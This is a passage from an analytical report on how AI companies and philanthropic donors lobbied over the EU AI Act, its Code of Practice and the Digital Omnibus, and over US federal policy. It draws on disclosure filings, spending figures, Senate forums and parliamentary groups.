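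The papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta then sent to governments were very specific. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained them from the Swedish government, and its account can be compared with the adopted law.

| Request | Who made it | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Put duties on whoever applies a model to a high-risk use | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google | Partly met: models are not high-risk by default, but developers have duties of their own |
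| Cover only the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly met: the heaviest duties apply only to these, lighter ones to the rest |
| Remove the role of independent experts | Microsoft | Largely met: developers must test the most capable models but may do it themselves |
| Replace environmental impact with energy efficiency | Microsoft | Largely met: developers document energy use only |
| Reject a separate tier for advanced models | Google | Refused |
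| Drop disclosure about copyrighted training material | Microsoft, Google, Meta | Refused: developers must publish a summary of training content |
| Limit transparency duties to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | Refused: providers must also tell people that they are using a chatbot |

The companies' requests were most successful on who checks the models and less successful on what developers must disclose. The US government had separately made a suggestion similar to Microsoft's, that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The list includes only requests that campaigners chose to report, and a complete comparison would need all 134 pages of Meta's document.

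The companies also disagreed with one another. On 13 October 2023 Microsoft sent governments an "updated position" asking the EU to concentrate on the most capable models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for them. Corporate Europe Observatory took the timing as evidence of inside knowledge, which is plausible, since diplomats talk to lobbyists. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated that the tier would cover about ten developers, including Microsoft and Google. Microsoft was therefore not trying to escape the rules by pointing to catastrophic risk, but it may have judged that some rules were coming and preferred a narrow set.

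European companies and governments pushed at least as hard. Mistral, founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks and employed about 18 people. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company at its founding, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. In Germany, Aleph Alpha was raising $500 million to build a competitor to the American models. At one of the last rounds of talks before December, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out. Mistral's founders had worked at Meta and Google, and its investors included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. But the French and German governments also had their own reason to protect domestic firms, because they wanted them to succeed. Comparing drafts therefore cannot show how much of a change was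 due to the companies and how much to the governments.

The deal of December 2023 set two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Every developer must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, although developers who release their models openly are exempt from some of the documentation. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that few models then reached. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Parliament and the Council added the chapter containing these rules during the negotiations (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025), even though a lobby backed by three large governments had wanted no rules for models at all.

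Companies had more success in narrowing which uses count as high-risk. Uber complained that the draft covered every AI system used in employment, and Snap objected to the treatment of software that sorts people by biometric features. Under the Commission's proposal, any system in a listed category was automatically high-risk. Parliament's version let providers opt out if they believed their system posed no significant risk of harm and notified the authorities. Microsoft supported the opt-out but wanted to keep the assessment in its own files and hand it over on request. More than a hundred civil society groups called the opt-out a dangerous loophole, and Parliament's own legal service advised that it gave producers too much discretion. Negotiators kept it, but the final Act requires providers who use it to record their reasons and register the system, which is more than Microsoft had proposed.

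Rights groups won several bans that do not appear in any company's paper, all of them on near-term harms. The Act prohibits building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet, using AI to read emotions at work and in schools, and predicting crime based only on a person's profile. Some of the groups' worst defeats, over policing and national security, came from governments that wanted exceptions for themselves and had little to do with company lobbying.

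Catastrophic risks gained the most attention between 2021 and 2023, going from no mention in the texts to a set of legal duties. For near-term harms, the texts gained bans but lost much of what Parliament had wanted for general-purpose models, above all the explicit list that included democracy and the environment. Most arguments against the rules appealed to innovation, and they led to exemptions and self-assessment. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT probably did more to bring about the new chapter on general-purpose models than any lobbyist, although the philanthropically funded Future of Life Institute was among those who had lobbied for such rules.

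### The Code of Practice

The Act left the practical meaning of these duties to a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 13 experts appointed by the Commission wrote successive drafts starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment.

Access to the experts was unequal. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with LobbyControl, is based on interviews with participants and leaked lobbying papers. Developers had their own workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those reportedly invited. The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings where they could not speak freely or type comments, but could submit questions beforehand, vote on one another's questions and react with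 emojis. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers, which was true by headcount. The Commission denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same channels, which is difficult to reconcile with the separate workshops for developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was more sympathetic. He noted that the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all, so inviting everyone while giving developers direct access could count as a compromise. The workshops also had a practical reason, because developers know how their models work and could refuse to sign.

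The consultants who helped to run the process also had commercial ties to developers. One was the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Its corporate members, including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year for access to its task forces and a say in its research priorities. Participants said that the consultants prepared meetings and summarised comments, but nobody has shown that the consultants slanted the summaries.

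The most telling evidence concerns one risk, "large-scale, illegal discrimination." The second draft separated systemic risks, which developers had to assess, from additional risks, which they could consider. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical words, to move discrimination to the optional list, and the third draft did so.

This does not prove that the companies' requests caused the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and simple software can also discriminate, as European welfare agencies have found. The drafters could have concluded on their own that discrimination did not fit this definition, and the third draft used the same test for other optional risks. However, the definition also mentions fundamental rights, so the law did not require the change. Eight current and former MEPs wrote to the Commission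 to express "great concern".

The same draft softened the copyright provisions. Developers would only have to "make reasonable efforts" to obtain information about datasets bought from others, rather than carry out "due diligence" on them. Writers' organisations objected, with little effect on that draft. Business Europe, the main employers' federation, had called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

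The final code, published in July 2025, named four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Under the coding rule used for the British sessions, catastrophic risks make up 2.5 of the four items, or 63 per cent, if cyberattacks count as half catastrophic and half near-term. The share would have been 50 per cent if discrimination had stayed as a fifth item. This shift towards catastrophic risks is what the distraction hypothesis predicts, but the companies' papers do not read like an attempt to frighten anyone. Google and Microsoft argued that the draft went beyond the Act and would stifle innovation, and they wanted a shorter list. The remaining risks were mostly catastrophic because the Act's definition gave the strongest grounds for keeping them. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft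 signed the final code. Meta, which had called the second draft a threat to innovation, refused.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. One part amended the AI Act, and another concerned data protection and related laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Commission presented the package as a way to cut compliance costs, with savings of €5 billion by 2029.

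The AI part passed quickly. In May 2026, Parliament and Council negotiators agreed to weaken some duties for industry and postpone others (Glismann and Köver, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, 2026). MEPs approved the deal in June, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

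The main change was a delay to the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and access to public services. These rules had been due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply 16 months later, from 2 December 2027, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that the duties themselves, such as risk management and human oversight, remain for all eight categories. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI took effect in August 2026 as planned. *EU AI Act implementation* (ALFIE) explains that smaller organisations got simpler obligations. The EU also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The title of the European Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), gives the ban and simplification equal prominence.

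In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause, and the US government had pressed for a pause that spring. The Commission also had a practical argument for delay, because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. Industry has some influence over these standards too. A participant in standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology firms often led the work, since following it takes hours a week that most NGOs cannot spare. That is one anonymous account, and standards can be late for reasons unrelated to industry influence.

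The innovation framing gained the most from the omnibus, because the omnibus's supporters used it to justify the whole package. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, lists the vocabulary as simplification, burden reduction and protecting Europe's competitiveness. The phrases resemble those in the lobbying papers on the Code of Practice, but they also matched the Commission's own programme, since its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had made competitiveness the theme of her second term before the package appeared. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act over-regulates, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone the demands on high-risk systems without reducing them. The postponement would probably still matter to a job applicant whom faulty software rejects in early 2027.

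The changes therefore delayed protection against near-term harms by 16 months in some of the most important areas and added one new ban. Catastrophic risks barely featured. The delay was aimed at high-risk uses, and the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

The data part may matter more to developers. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* for the German news site netzpolitik.org, reported that on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. The effect on privacy, a near-term harm, would be permanent, while the postponement of the high-risk rules will expire.

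### What academic studies add

All four cases depend on a few requests that somebody chose to report. Academic researchers have tried to use larger sets of documents. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) analysed responses to the Commission's public consultations on AI. Every type of respondent had concerns about the technology and supported some kind of regulation, but businesses worried less than others and preferred looser rules. The gap was wider in countries with strong AI industries, which fits the behaviour of France and Germany in 2023. These findings cannot show whose preferences the Commission followed.

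Consultations may be a better place to look for influence than the amendments that attract most attention. *David and Goliath* (2019), a study of privacy lobbying in the EU, calls the consultation before a bill the usual core of lobbying. At that stage of the data protection debate, the divide was between industry and civil society rather than between political parties, and both sides built coalitions. The expert group's work on AI took place even earlier in the process, and some of the most important changes to it happened before any draft was public.

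Software can make the comparison on a larger scale. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) matched lobby groups' position papers with MEPs' speeches, based on similar meaning as well as wording, and checked the links against declared meetings and retweets. Like the meeting counts, the links do not show whether lobby groups changed MEPs' positions or sought out MEPs who already agreed with them.

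*Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), a master's thesis, concentrates on the Council, which has fewer public records than Parliament. Padeiro, a former intern at Portugal's mission to the EU, interviewed policymakers about lobbying by Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Padeiro assumes that this lobbying influenced the Act and sets out to show how. The thesis can therefore describe what the companies did, but it cannot test whether the Council's text would have been different without the lobbying.

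## What US lobbying filings reveal and what they leave out

Companies' quarterly reports under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act come closer than European records to linking money with subjects, because each report lists the issues the lobbyists raised. But the Act covers only direct lobbying, so most forums where members of Congress and their staff hear about AI fall outside it.

### How to read a filing

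OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers the last three months of 2025 and gives a single figure for expenses, $890,000. It then has three pages, one for each "general issue area" that the company chose from a fixed list of codes: CPI for the computer industry, CPT for copyright and patents, and SCI for science and technology. Each page has a free-text field for "specific lobbying issues", followed by the bodies that OpenAI's lobbyists contacted and the lobbyists' names. Under CPI, OpenAI described the issues as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Under SCI, it listed contacts with the Senate, the House of Representatives, the White House Office and the departments of Commerce and Labor.

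Lobbyists don't have to report on the form which legislators they met, how often, or what they wanted. The form also doesn't divide the money by subject, so most of the $890,000 might have gone to copyright, or hardly any of it. The contact with the Department of Labor suggests that OpenAI discussed jobs, which the entry doesn't mention.

Companies can choose to give much more detail in their filings. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, named four bills in its trade entry and stated in the other entries that no specific legislation was pending (Nvidia, 2026). The form also asks about lobbyists' earlier government jobs, and four of Nvidia's five lobbyists had worked in Congress or federal agencies.

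Companies can choose between two accounting methods, which makes their totals harder to compare. Anthropic (2026) used the definitions in the Act, which cover only federal lobbying. Nvidia used the tax code's definition, which also covers lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the public.

### What the companies spent

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Of this, $37.2 million came in the fourth quarter, 38 per cent more than a year earlier. Filings don't divide their totals by subject, so any such figure depends on a rule for how much of each filing to count as AI.

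AI's share of lobbying looks much larger by headcount than by spending. More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, according to a study by the consumer group Public Citizen, reported in Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). But lobbying of all kinds topped $5 billion that year, according to *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026), so AI's share of the money was under 3 per cent. The two figures are compatible if most of these lobbyists spent little time on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that 1,448 of them, or 30 per cent, worked for software and services companies, which implies a total of about 4,800. The $130 million spent on AI lobbying therefore averages about $27,000 each, far less than a lobbyist's annual pay.

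The other 70 per cent worked for clients in industries such as health care, media, finance, manufacturing and defence. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business association, had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Public Citizen classed 91 of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists as corporations or corporate trade groups.

The table shows how much six companies reported spending on all lobbying, including on issues other than AI, in the first half of 2026. Most of the totals come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), with exact amounts from the filings where available.

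| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.08m | $5.99m | −15% |
| Google | $2.86m | $3.57m | +25% |
| Microsoft | $2.39m | $2.69m | +13% |
| Anthropic | $1.56m | $1.97m | +26% |
| Nvidia | $1.29m | $1.25m | −3% |
| OpenAI | $1.02m | $1.20m | +18% |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two specialist AI developers, increased their lobbying spending fastest over the year. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic had spent only $360,000 and OpenAI $560,000. Meta still spends several times as much as either, although much of that goes to lobbying on child safety, privacy and tax.

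Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct. POGO's percentages imply that the three spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies themselves reported about $4.4 million. POGO may have added the income that outside lobbying firms reported from the same clients. If so, it counted some money twice, because a company's total should already include what it pays such firms. The growth rates are probably more reliable than the total.

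A company's lobbying total can also depend on which subsidiaries are counted. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports $4.13 million for Alphabet, Google's parent company, in the first quarter, which includes several subsidiaries. The main Google filing lists $2.86 million.

### What they said they raised

The free-text fields show how differently the companies describe their work. The bill counts below are for distinct bills, because companies often list the same bill under several codes.

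| Report | AI-related subjects | Bills named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, last quarter of 2025 | Copyright, cybersecurity, privacy, cloud computing and infrastructure | None |
| Nvidia, first quarter of 2026 | Export controls above all; also energy, workforce training and competition policy | 4 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Export controls, military use, jobs, children's safety, standards and oversight, energy, health care | 14 |
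| Meta, first quarter of 2026 | Children's safety, fraud, copyright, export controls, wearable devices, energy permits | About 40 |
| Google, last quarter of 2025 | Children's safety, copyright, chip exports, testing of AI models, energy permits | More than 70 |

Microsoft lobbied in the first quarter on subjects including AI in education, cloud computing, copyright and children's online safety, according to Axios. The longer text reproduced by Quiver Quantitative (2026), a financial data site, also covers government procurement, cybersecurity and surveillance law.

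Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter is detailed enough to code by theme, and almost all of it concerns AI. It contains 25 distinct lines:

- Eight concern military use, government procurement or national security.
- Six concern export controls, meaning limits on selling advanced chips and other technology abroad, or distillation, which is training one model on another's output.
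- Four concern jobs and the economy, two concern children, and two concern standards and oversight.
- Energy, health care and the federal budget have one each.

Under the coding rule used for the British and European forums, the lines on jobs and children count as near-term harms, at 24 per cent, and those on energy and research funding count towards the innovation framing, at 8 per cent. No line names a catastrophic risk. A generous coder might give half a point each to the lines on oversight, military AI, critical infrastructure and "national security safeguards", which would bring catastrophic risks to 8 per cent. The remaining 60 to 68 per cent falls under "other", mostly because national security does not fit any of the three themes. An export control, for example, may be meant to keep AI from a hostile army, to protect America's commercial lead, or both.

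The filing is poor evidence about whether Anthropic raised catastrophic risks with legislators. Axios described the company as lobbying on "AI safety standards", but the form lists only "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could equally cover technical rules on compatibility. A company could use that line whether it wanted to warn Congress about loss of control or to argue that the danger was remote.

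Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is harder still to find. Public Citizen described blocking state rules as one aim of AI lobbying in 2025, but the word "preemption" doesn't appear in the reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia or Meta, or in Google's entries on science, copyright and consumer protection. Lobbyists could have raised it under a general heading such as "artificial intelligence". Energy lobbying is also hard to trace. According to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026), OpenAI hired lobbyists as it needed a larger presence in Congress for fights over data centres and energy use, but its filing mentions only "infrastructure".

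Long entries can also mislead by including outdated items. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed in January, lists a "Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024", although any bill introduced in 2024 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The text of the next filing, which Quiver Quantitative also reproduces, begins almost identically and still lists the 2024 bill. Google's staff may be copying entries forward. A researcher who counted each line as a subject Google raised that quarter would overcount.

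Quarterly changes are more informative when a company rewrites its entries. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter lists contacts with Congress and the White House and has 16 distinct lines, including one on its "acceptable use policy", the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that made its models unavailable, according to Axios. The second-quarter report adds the Commerce and Treasury departments to the bodies contacted, and it also adds several bills on military AI. The "User Wellbeing" entry disappeared, although a newly listed bill on children's safety, the GUARD Act, may partly have replaced it. The filings seem to follow a company's troubles with the government more closely than they follow public concern about any kind of risk.

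### Companies on opposite sides

Two companies that list the same bill in their filings may be on opposite sides of it. Meta and Google both listed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Nvidia opposed the bill. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy Nvidia's chips, supported it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the investor site Stocktwits in *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC*. Meta's and Google's entries don't show which side either company took.

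In December 2025 lawmakers left the Act out of the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) plausibly credits Nvidia's lobbying. But the White House had also opposed the Act, as Transport Topics noted in *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, and a president's objection probably matters more to his party in Congress than a company's.

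OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed over AI legislation in Illinois in spring 2026. Munis reported that OpenAI supported a bill that would exempt developers of the most advanced models from liability for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic supported another bill, SB3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans. It would also create a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Neither position appears in the companies' federal filings because these were state bills.

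Both bills were about catastrophe, so a count of attention to each risk would treat them the same. However, one would have limited developers' liability, and the other would have given the state more information. The distraction hypothesis, in which companies talk about catastrophe for their own ends, fits the liability bill better. But OpenAI could argue, as other industries have, that unlimited liability for rare disasters would keep useful products off the market.

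### Lobbying and access that the forms miss

A company can leave some lobbying out of its disclosures by changing which entity files them. Google included the cost of senior executives' lobbying until early 2020, when it moved its in-house lobbyists into a subsidiary, Google Client Services. According to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report*, Google reasoned that its parent company no longer needed to register because it no longer had in-house lobbyists. William Luneburg, a law professor who co-edited a manual on the Act, told the group's research arm that this was "just a shell game". Google replied that the change was technical and complied fully with disclosure law, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. The omitted contacts may matter most, because a chief executive can get a meeting with a Senate leader more easily than a staff lobbyist can.

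Some outside lobbying firms also represent more than one AI company. In early 2026, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists between them. Thirty of these worked for firms that represented at least two of the six, according to *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), a report by Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. A legislator who meets one of those 30 may hear several clients' views in a single conversation.

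Trade associations report their total lobbying spending, but not how much each member contributed. The Data Center Coalition's reports, for example, show that it spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, but not which members the money came from. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires an association to identify outside organisations only if they pay it more than $5,000 in a quarter and also take an active part in planning or controlling its lobbying, so members that only pay dues can go unnamed. A company that wants to oppose a popular child safety bill without attaching its name may prefer to lobby through an association.

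The Act also leaves out much of what a policy forum does. Testimony to a congressional committee, public speeches and written answers to a legislator's request do not count as lobbying contacts. Congressional caucuses are the nearest American equivalent to the British parliamentary groups. House rules bar them from accepting money, goods or services from private organisations, so a company could not pay for a secretariat as Deloitte did for the AI group in London. Instead, outside bodies work alongside the caucuses. A charity called the Internet Education Foundation runs an advisory committee for the Congressional Internet Caucus, with members from companies, trade associations and public interest groups. It holds briefings for congressional staff and an annual conference with corporate sponsors. This separation protects the caucus from depending directly on a sponsor, but it also means that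 staff at a briefing cannot look up the sponsors in an official register, and a charity need not publish its donors' names.

The Special Competitive Studies Project is harder to classify. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded it in 2021 to work on technological competition with China. It grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and Schmidt chaired. The commission included senior figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and in its 2021 final report it warned that America was unprepared to compete in AI. The project now publishes policy advice, briefs officials and holds a large technology exhibition in Washington where companies show their products. Schmidt's funding is philanthropic in form, but he has also invested in AI companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, so it belongs in the borderline category.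 Under the coding rule, most of the project's work would count towards the innovation framing, though it also takes the military risks of AI seriously in its reports.

Sponsored travel is better documented than lobbying. Since 2007, organisations that employ lobbyists have generally been able to pay only for short trips by House members and their staff, built around a one-day event. Non-profits that do not employ lobbyists can pay for several days, and some of them take company money. Travellers must get approval beforehand and file a public report afterwards listing the sponsor, cost and itinerary. Universities have more freedom. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which has corporate members, runs a summer course on AI for congressional staff. Unlike lobbying filings, the travel reports link a sponsor to a programme, so researchers could code the itineraries by theme in the same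 way as the British group's agendas.

### Nine forums in the Senate

The most ambitious attempt to teach American legislators about AI, a series of nine closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums, had no sponsors. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held them between September and December 2023. Senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, helped run them. Rounds and Heinrich also co-chaired the Senate's AI caucus. More than 150 people took part in total.

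| Subject | Date in 2023 | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Opening forum | 13 September | Other |
| Supporting innovation | 24 October | Innovation framing |
| The workforce | 1 November | Near-term harms |
| High-impact uses, such as health and finance | 1 November | Near-term harms |
| Elections and democracy | 8 November | Near-term harms |
| Privacy and liability | 8 November | Near-term harms |
| Transparency and copyright | 29 November | Near-term harms |
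| Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | 6 December | Catastrophic risks |
| National security | 6 December | Other |

Near-term harms accounted for 56 per cent of the forums, and catastrophic risks and the innovation framing for 11 per cent each. If the national security forum counts as half catastrophic because of weapons, the share for catastrophic risks rises to 17 per cent, well above the roughly 3 per cent in the British group's programmes.

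The guest list for the first forum was less balanced. Of the more than 20 guests, about half ran or had run technology companies, among them Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Schmidt. The others included trade union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone reportedly raised a hand, but the question was too broad to commit anyone to a particular rule. Some senators, including Elizabeth Warren, objected to letting executives brief the Senate in private.

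Legislators and staff at the forum on doomsday scenarios heard both sides of the argument. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both think advanced AI could escape human control, took part alongside Andrew Ng, a prominent sceptic, and Martin Casado, a venture capitalist at Andreessen Horowitz who has called for more evidence before regulating. Those at the London session with Yann LeCun heard mainly one side.

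The senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. After an introduction, its eight policy chapters match the last eight forums, with five on near-term harms and one each on catastrophic risks and innovation. However, the title and the largest funding request emphasize innovation. The roadmap's largest specific commitment was a call for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research and development, a target taken from the commission that Schmidt had chaired. On discrimination, privacy and safety testing, it mostly encouraged committees to consider legislation. Civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, responded with a "shadow report" that accused the senators of putting industry's interests first.

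The roadmap gave the most space to near-term harms and made its firmest proposal on innovation. The executives who attended the forums may have contributed to that. But the $32 billion target predated the forums by more than two years, and senators from both parties can agree on spending more easily than on a liability rule. The case does show that companies can play a prominent part in educating legislators without paying for it, because legislators want to hear from them.

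### Did attention follow the money?

Nobody seems to have coded congressional hearings on AI by theme over several years, so we can't yet properly compare hearing topics with quarterly lobbying spending. The closest substitute is a list of bills. POGO reported in October 2026 that members had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, and that the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, put about half of them under "mitigating harms". That share would be hard to explain if lobbying had driven harms off the agenda, but introducing a bill takes almost no effort and most bills never get a vote.

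Two hearings show how much the tone changed. In May 2023, at a Senate judiciary subcommittee hearing called "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", Altman suggested licensing the most powerful models. In May 2025, at a Senate commerce committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. The first title counts as risk framing and the second as innovation framing. Altman's position also changed, but Republicans had won control of the Senate in between, and the majority party chooses the chairs who call hearings and write their titles.

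The timing is evidence against lobbying by AI developers being the main cause of the turn to competitiveness. President Trump signed an order in January 2025 that made American "global dominance" in AI official policy. In that quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent only $920,000 on lobbying. POGO attributes roughly $37 million in lobbying spending to OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia since the start of 2024, about half of it in the first nine months of 2026. The three companies averaged about $6 million a quarter in 2026, compared with $2.3 million in the previous two years. This large increase came a year or more after the turn to competitiveness.

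Companies also picked up the government's wording. When the administration asked for ideas on an AI action plan in early 2025, OpenAI opened its reply by quoting the president's order, then warned about the Chinese Communist Party. Companies had already used the China argument for years, so the influence may have run both ways. Older firms such as Meta and Google had been spending heavily throughout, and the industry had other ways to reach a new president, including election money. AI companies and investors have given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

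Congress's concern about rivalry with China also had causes outside the industry. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, which alarmed legislators who had never met an AI lobbyist. This concern doesn't always help companies. The members of Congress who felt it most strongly wrote the bills that would restrict Nvidia's sales, and after the GAIN AI Act failed they turned to a stricter bill.

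The industry's most visible defeat came soon after the "Winning the AI Race" hearing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from the president's budget bill, after objections from state officials, child safety campaigners and musicians. Large technology companies had wanted relief from differing state laws. The innovation argument was then at its most influential in Washington, but it was not enough to pass a measure that senators thought would leave children and artists unprotected.

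In 2026 the three companies spent more on lobbying than ever while concern about AI's risks was rising, and the administration that had called for AI dominance began to discuss reviewing models before release. The most likely explanation is that companies spend more when they expect regulation. A researcher who looked only at the two trends might conclude that lobbying makes politicians worry about AI.

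Lobbying may have more influence on the remedies government chooses than on which risks get its attention, and one clue comes from the same year. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets companies voluntarily give the government their models for a cybersecurity assessment of up to 30 days before release. OpenAI had backed the order and worked on it with the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on the executive branch.

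## Forums and fellowships paid for by philanthropy

Foundations and wealthy individuals also pay to bring AI to legislators' attention. Donors worried about catastrophic risks have funded a British parliamentary group, a campaign among MPs and peers, staff in US congressional offices and lobbying in Brussels. If company money can steer legislators' attention, philanthropic money should be able to as well. The same doubts about selection and outside events apply.

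Many of these donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members consider preventing human extinction one of the highest priorities.

### A parliamentary group for future generations

The APPG for Future Generations encouraged MPs and peers to give more weight to the long term. AI was at most one of its subjects, so the group is a test of whether donors can raise interest in distant risks generally. Sam and Caroline took over the secretariat in late 2018 with about £30,000 in initial funding. Sam had a background in effective altruism and the civil service, and Caroline in defence, foresight and think tanks. Sam recalls in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* that the secretariat's work came to reflect both backgrounds, so a secretariat can evidently shape a programme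 without any instruction from a donor.

The APPG on Future Generations named four charitable funders in its 2019–20 report: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $250,000 and Effective Altruism Funds over $60,000, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. Together these grants averaged roughly £70,000 a year from late 2018, somewhat less than the value of the AI group's secretariat in 2024–25. About four-fifths of the money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whereas the AI group had 19 funders, so on funding alone the group for future generations was more exposed to a single donor's wishes.

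MPs and peers regularly attended the group's evidence sessions. The speakers included a Nobel laureate and a former NATO ambassador, according to Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, which argued for more funding. In its 2020–21 report, the secretariat of the APPG for Future Generations was proud and rather surprised at how much had changed. Sam's later review was more modest. It found noticeable improvements in how the government assesses risk, some improvement in who is accountable for it, and minimal progress on a commissioner for future generations in Scotland, with overall policy change "less than hoped". It is hard to credit even the improvements to the group, because the Covid pandemic began midway through its work and gave ministers a much stronger reason to rethink risk planning.

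### ControlAI's campaign in Westminster

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Since late 2024 its staff have contacted UK parliamentarians, briefed those who agreed to meet and asked them to sign a statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, of whom 93 were members of Parliament's two Houses, split almost equally, and 32 were members of the devolved legislatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the source of these figures, was written by lgonza and another member of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. This conflict of interest is disclosed in the paper. ControlAI supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft.

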